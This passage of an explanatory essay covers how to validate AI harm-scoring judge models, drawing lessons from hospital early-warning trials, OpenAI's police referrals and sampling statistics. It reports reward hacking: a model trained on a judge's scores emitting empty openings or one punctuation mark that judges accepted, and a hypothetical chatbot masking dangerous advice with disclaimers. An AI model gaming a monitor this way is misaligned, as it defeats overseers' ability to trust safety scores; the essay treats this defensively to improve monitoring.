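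The figure for referrals to law enforcement, the most drastic response, is the least informative. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 between July and September 2026. OpenAI's announcement didn't include a figure for an earlier quarter, a breakdown by country, the number of arrests or charges, or the number of conversations the referrals came from. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this is roughly one referral for every five million of them, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is too many or too few.

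According to Rijo, OpenAI's policy is to notify the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, and trained staff review automated flags in context. Users don't have to name a target, a method and a time to meet the criteria. This makes sense for preventing violence, since few people would set out all three, but it relies more on the reviewers' judgement, which leaves more room for both false alarms and missed cases.

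OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to news reports about two cases. In one, Brazilian police arrested a farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

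Two cases out of more than 200 can't show how often referrals are right, particularly since OpenAI chose them. To estimate how often they are, the company would have to follow up every referral, or a random sample, and record what the police found. It would also need to publish how many flags its staff reviewed and rejected, because a system that produces 300 flags for every 200 referrals is very different from one that produces 300,000. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't said which of these numbers it will include.

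## What changes once people act on the score

Even if OpenAI followed up every referral and found that all of them were right, it still wouldn't know whether the referrals had prevented any violence. A score is accurate if the cases it marks as grave are grave, but it is beneficial only if people suffer less harm because someone used it. Even an accurate score has no benefit if the warning comes too late, nobody responds, or the response doesn't help. Hospitals have tested for benefit as well as accuracy, with mixed results.

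### Accurate alerts with no effect

The alert in *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013) was good at identifying patients in danger. Of the 2,353 patients with an alert, 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of the 17,678 without one. But the researchers had a nurse notified about only some of the patients with alerts, and those patients did not differ from the others with alerts in deaths or transfers to intensive care.

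One possible remedy is to alert people who can do more. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef, Chen and colleagues sent alerts to a rapid response team, a mobile group of clinicians who treat deteriorating ward patients. Of the patients whose alerts were sent, 17.8% moved to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts stayed hidden. Deaths didn't fall either, though patients went home sooner. The trial had only 571 patients, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

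The MERIT trial of 2005 tested the response team itself by introducing one in 12 Australian hospitals while 11 others carried on as before. Staff could call the team if, for example, a patient's pulse rose above 140 or they were seriously worried. Over six months, the hospitals with teams had 5.31 cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with 5.86 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had improved since the trial began, so a hospital that compared only its own figures before and after introducing a team would have credited the team with an improvement that also occurred in hospitals without one.

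One likely reason for the result is that staff often didn't call the teams, which attended only 30% of the patients admitted to intensive care. There is little evidence of benefit in poorer countries so far. *Vital sign-based Early Warning Scores in low- and middle-income countries* identified five studies that measured deaths, and none found a statistically significant difference.

### Three systems with fewer deaths

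Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital operator, had better results. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar et al., 2020) followed 19 of its hospitals as they adopted a learned risk score at different times. The system sent an alert when a patient's risk of deteriorating within 12 hours reached 8%. Among patients who reached that threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days at hospitals already using the system, compared with 20.4% at hospitals not yet using it. After adjustment for illness and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system.

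The score missed about half of all deteriorations at that threshold, so high sensitivity can't explain the gain. Escobar and colleagues found no change in treatment that explained it, and they couldn't rule out a general improvement in hospital culture. But such an improvement would probably also have helped patients who never reached the threshold, and deaths in that group fell by only 3%, which could be chance.

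The most favourable randomised trial tested CONCERN, a score based on how nurses document care. Worried nurses check a patient more often and write more notes, and the software detects this pattern. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 37 hospital units to work with the score and 37 to work without it. There were 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with the score and 265 in 27,869 without it. The adjusted risk of death was 36% lower with the score.

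NEJM Journal Watch calculates from the raw death rates, 0.55% and 0.95%, that the score prevented one death for every 250 patients. That probably overstates the benefit slightly, because the group without the score included 12 intensive care units and the group with it only nine. Applying the adjusted reduction to the 0.95% gives about one death prevented for every 300 patients. The analysis also stopped at each patient's first recorded event, so its death counts leave out anyone who made an unplanned move to intensive care and then died there. Such moves were more common with the score by about 1.8 per 1,000 stays, which is too few to explain the whole difference in deaths, 4.0 per 1,000.

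A sepsis alert tested in five Saudi hospitals is harder to interpret. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a stepped-wedge trial in which the alert first ran silently on all 45 wards, and then every two months five more wards began to display it. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports the main result, a 15% lower adjusted risk of death in hospital among 60,055 patients.

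Without adjustment, the death rate was no lower with the alert (3.2%) than without it (3.1%), according to the summary by Critical Care Reviews. Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the published article for never discussing this. The raw comparison isn't fair either, because the wards displayed the alert mostly in the later months, when more patients had COVID-19 (11.8% with the alert, 5.2% without). The adjusted result therefore depends on how well the statistical model corrected for the pandemic. Even after adjustment, patients in the alert group were more likely to start dialysis or similar kidney treatment and to catch *C. difficile*, a gut infection whose risk rises with antibiotic use.

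Adams and colleagues (2022) studied another sepsis alert, TREWS, in five American hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the adjusted risk of death was about 19% lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. All of these patients had alerts, so the study compares fast and slow responses, not patients with and without alerts. Clinicians may also respond faster when a case is clear or the ward is quiet, and either could improve survival by itself.

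### What came with the score

The systems differed in what happened after an alert.

| System | What followed an alert | Adjusted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 ward alert | A nurse received a notification | No difference |
| Rapid response trial | The response team received the alert | No difference |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurses checked the record, then a response nurse assessed the patient and called the doctor | 16% lower |
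| CONCERN | Nurses and doctors saw a green, yellow or red icon and could open the reasons for it | 36% lower |
| Saudi sepsis alert | Nurses and doctors had to acknowledge the alert, then follow a sepsis assessment | 15% lower |

At Kaiser Permanente, the remote nurses protected ward staff from false alarms and followed up each case to make sure colleagues completed the agreed steps. The response nurses were on duty at all hours and had no regular patients of their own. By contrast, Escobar and colleagues cite a hospital that automated the older NEWS score without such support. Nurses there largely ignored the score, and outcomes didn't change.

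The CONCERN trial had the largest reduction even though its hospitals kept their existing procedures, so the trials don't show that only a formal response procedure works. CONCERN's score went to the whole team, which may have made it easier for a worried nurse to persuade a doctor. The trials also used different scores on different patients, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the response. They do show that a company shouldn't expect much from a dashboard of severity scores that nobody has the time or authority to act on.

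### True alarms that look false

When a response to an alarm prevents the predicted harm, the alarm looks like a mistake. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, the discussion of early rescue ends with the question "was that rescue ever going to be needed?", which nobody can answer for a single patient.

The effect on accuracy figures can be large. With a threshold of 5, the invented company from earlier sections flagged 200 of 2,000 sessions and caught 41 of the 58 harmful ones. Suppose reviewers step in while the agents are still working and prevent the harm in 30 of those 41. An analyst who later counts only the harm that occurred would get the figures in the last column.

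| | If nobody acts | After reviewers prevent 30 harms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions among the 200 flagged | 41 | 11 |
| Harmful sessions among the 1,800 not flagged | 17 | 17 |
| Positive predictive value | 20.5% | 5.5% |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |

The judge hasn't changed, but it now appears to miss most of the harm. If the company raised its threshold in response, it would lose some of the reviews that were preventing harm. Retraining the judge on these records would be worse, because the judge would learn to score sessions like the 30 rescued ones as harmless.

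Comparisons between warning systems can go wrong in the same way. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested the learned score for children in intensive care from the previous section. Over 90 days, the score gave warning of 73% of emergencies, while the unit's twice-daily staff meetings identified only 23%. But the score ran silently, so staff could act only on the meetings' warnings. They presumably watched the children named as high risk more closely and prevented some emergencies, which the figures don't count. The 23% therefore probably understates how well the meetings identified children at risk, though the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it.

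When a reviewer stops a flagged action, the harm doesn't happen, so a correct flag can look like a false alarm. A company can reduce this problem by recording what the reviewer found at the time of the flag, separately from what happened afterwards. If the reviewer writes "The agent was about to delete the only copy, and I stopped it", the flag counts as a true alarm even though no data was lost. This still relies on the reviewer's opinion of what would have happened.

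### Alerts that help create the outcome

An alert can also affect the data used to judge whether it was right. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of Epic's model in two Houston emergency departments where doctors could already see its alerts. A patient counted as having sepsis only if their organ function had worsened and a doctor had ordered both blood cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to place those orders, and a patient with worsening organ function would then count as a confirmed case.

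The orders may also have triggered alerts, because they can raise the model's score. A doctor who suspects sepsis and starts treatment may then receive an alert about it. In half of the 2,253 visits with both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun. Such an alert may give doctors no new information but still count as correct when accuracy is measured over the whole visit. Ostermayer and colleagues found that 31% of alerts were correct when sepsis at any time in the visit counted, but only 7.6% were correct when sepsis had to follow the alert within six hours.

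Outcomes that are themselves staff decisions are especially easy for a score to influence. The model in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* predicts a combined outcome of cardiac arrest, death, a call to the rapid response team or a transfer to intensive care. At Stanford Hospital, its alert prompted a nurse and a doctor to meet and work through a checklist. If they decided on a transfer, the prediction would come true, whether or not the patient needed it. In the CONCERN trial, unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25% while deaths fell. Those transfers may have saved lives, but a later accuracy study that counted transfers as deterioration would count events the score had helped to cause as correct predictions.

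For a judge model, the equivalent outcome is a reviewer's verdict of "confirmed harm". A reviewer who knows that a session scored 9 may look harder for damage and confirm harm when the evidence is unclear. If the company also searches for misuse of a leaked key only after a session is flagged, it will find misuse only in flagged sessions. To prevent both problems, the company can hide the scores from reviewers, mix some unflagged sessions into the queue, and search every session in the queue equally hard.

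### Harm in the cases nobody reads

Many companies review only the transcripts the judge flags, so they see its false alarms but not the harm it misses. The most direct remedy is to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, but finding no harm in the sample is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged transcripts and find none that are harmful. The 3 ÷ n rule used for false flags shows that the true share of harmful transcripts could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, about one in 20 samples of this size would contain none. If the company has 10 million unflagged transcripts, as many as 10,000 could be harmful, though the true number could also be zero.

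The judge's sensitivity is just as uncertain. If reviewers confirmed harm in 900 flagged transcripts over the same period, the judge could have caught anywhere from about 8% of the harmful transcripts (900 ÷ 10,900) to all of them. To lower the upper limit on missed transcripts from 10,000 to 100, reviewers would have to read 300,000 unflagged transcripts and again find no harm. At five minutes each, that would take one full-time reviewer about 12 years.

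Reviewers find missed harm faster if they concentrate on transcripts scored just below the threshold, but this can weaken the limit they can put on missed harm overall. Suppose 200,000 of the unflagged transcripts scored 5 or 6, and the other 9.8 million scored lower. If reviewers read 1,500 from each group and find no harm, the upper limit on the harmful share is 0.2% in both. Up to 400 transcripts in the first group could then be harmful, and up to 19,600 in the second. Reading more transcripts from just below the threshold is better for improving the judge, while sampling each group in proportion to its size is better for publishing a limit on missed harm.

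Reports from other sources can help estimate a judge's sensitivity where random samples are too small. If users report 50 harmful conversations and the judge had flagged 20 of them, its sensitivity is roughly 40%. If it flagged 80 harmful conversations in total, there were probably about 200. These estimates assume that users' reports are independent of the judge's flags. But users and judges probably both notice blatant harm most easily, and both are likely to miss a chatbot that quietly persuades someone to stop taking their medication. In that case, the true sensitivity is lower than 40%.

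### Training a model on the judge's score

The judge's errors matter more when a company uses its scores to choose or train a model. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the lowest average harm score. The versions' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and so do the judge's errors in those averages, perhaps because it gives polite replies lower scores. If both follow a normal distribution, the winning version will typically score about 0.8 points below the average version, but only half of that advantage will be real. Scoring more conversations won't help, since the judge makes the same error about that version every time.

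Training a model on the score is riskier than using the score to choose between finished versions. Training repeatedly changes the model in whatever direction improves the score, so it can expose weaknesses in the judge that ordinary text rarely does. A chatbot trained to get low harm scores might learn to give the same dangerous advice with a disclaimer and a helpline number, which would lower the score without making the user any safer.

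*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case from training on questions with known answers. A judge model compared each response with the correct answer and rewarded a match. The model in training stopped answering and produced only short openings, such as a statement that it would solve the problem step by step, and the judge accepted them. Other judges, including some of the strongest at the time, also accepted empty openings or even a single punctuation mark. Training a judge on such responses, labelled as wrong, nearly removed the weakness. That fix works for tricks that someone has already discovered, and a harm judge has no correct answers that could be used to discover them.

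Evidence that a judge was accurate before training may not apply afterwards, because the trained model writes differently. Developers can use a second judge from another company that plays no part in training, and have people rate a random sample of conversations after each round. If the training judge's scores keep improving while the people's ratings don't, the model is probably exploiting the judge.

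### Testing a judge in stages

Medical researchers usually test a prediction model on old records, then on live data without showing anyone the results, and only then on its effect on patients. A company could adapt this sequence for a severity judge:

1. **Define the use.** Write down who will act on the score, what they can do, and which errors would do most damage.
2. **Test the rubric on people.** Have several people who know the harm score the same cases separately. If they disagree about what the levels mean, rewrite the rubric before involving a model.
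3. **Test the judge.** Compare its scores with labels from people who haven't seen them, using new cases and reporting each type of harm separately.
4. **Run it silently.** Score the company's own live sessions without showing anyone the results or acting on them.
5. **Set the threshold.** Use labelled cases from the silent run, the costs of errors and the reviewers' capacity, then check the threshold on later cases.
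6. **Audit unflagged cases.** Once the judge is in use, keep reading a random sample of what it doesn't flag.
7. **Measure the effect.** Find out whether less harm happens when people act on the scores.
8. **Repeat after changes.** A new judge, prompt, product or group of users can invalidate earlier results. Rescoring an anchor set helps show how far back to go.

The Philadelphia study is a good model for the silent run. Tweedy and colleagues chose the threshold beforehand because it had caught 80% of emergencies in old records. On live data it caught 73%, with almost the same number of alerts. The drop could be chance, since there were only 99 emergencies, but live data can also arrive late or not at all. When a data request failed, the team's software used the last available data, a problem that old records wouldn't have revealed. A version with 12 inputs instead of 550 caught 69% in the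 silent run, so a hospital without the staff to maintain hundreds of data feeds might reasonably choose it.

Companies have an advantage over hospitals in measuring the effect because monitoring software can easily randomise sessions. Kaiser Permanente had neither the technical means nor the approval to randomise individual patients. Ignoring a session that scores 10 for the sake of an experiment would be wrong, but many companies have more sessions near the threshold than reviewers can read, and they could randomly choose which of those to review. If 10% of these sessions would end in harm without review, and review prevents half of those cases, a trial would need about 435 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People who don't know which sessions were reviewed should then check both groups for harm.

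Two medical guidelines can help people report and check such tests. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what a study of a prediction model should report, including where the data came from, how the researchers defined the outcome and how they handled missing values. Tweedy and colleagues followed it. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers decide whether a study's design could have distorted its results. Its questions cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis.

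Both guidelines are for clinical prediction models, but most of their questions also apply to model judges. In Apollo Research's study of coding agents, a reader using PROBAST+AI would probably question both the artificially inserted failures and the model-generated severity labels. A company would need to add details specific to judge models, such as the exact version, the full prompt, the temperature and how much of each transcript the judge read. Complete reporting helps other people find a study's weaknesses but doesn't correct them.

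### Keeping up with new models

The main objection to this sequence is that it is too slow. The silent run in Philadelphia lasted 90 days, and its results appeared six months after it ended. In that time, an AI company might replace both its judge and the chatbot that the judge monitors. The evidence would then describe a system no longer in use, and users would have gone without a monitor that might have helped them.

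A company can answer much of this by matching the work to the stakes.

| Use of the score | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| Choosing which transcripts researchers read first | Stages 1 to 3, with a small sample |
| Deciding which sessions nobody reads | Stages 1 to 6 |
| Pausing agents, suspending users or contacting the police | All eight stages, with a person checking each decision until the results are in |

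Some stages are also much faster for software. The Philadelphia team needed three months to observe 99 emergencies, whereas a company with millions of sessions a day can collect a large silent sample overnight. People still need time to label the sample, and some harms take weeks to appear. Meanwhile, the company can run the new judge silently beside the old one, so users keep their existing protection.

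The rubric, the labelled cases and the reviewers' procedures can be kept through several versions of the judge. The hospital results seem to depend heavily on how people respond to the scores, so evidence that reviewers act quickly and effectively also remains useful after an update, provided the new judge sends them similar cases.

This answer is weakest for rare, catastrophic harm. A company that changes its judge every two months may never see enough real catastrophes to test any one version, however many sessions it scores. Constructed cases can show that a judge recognises some catastrophes, but not how many it would miss in use. For those harms, other protections should stay in place even when the score is low, such as backups or a requirement that a person approve every deletion of production data.
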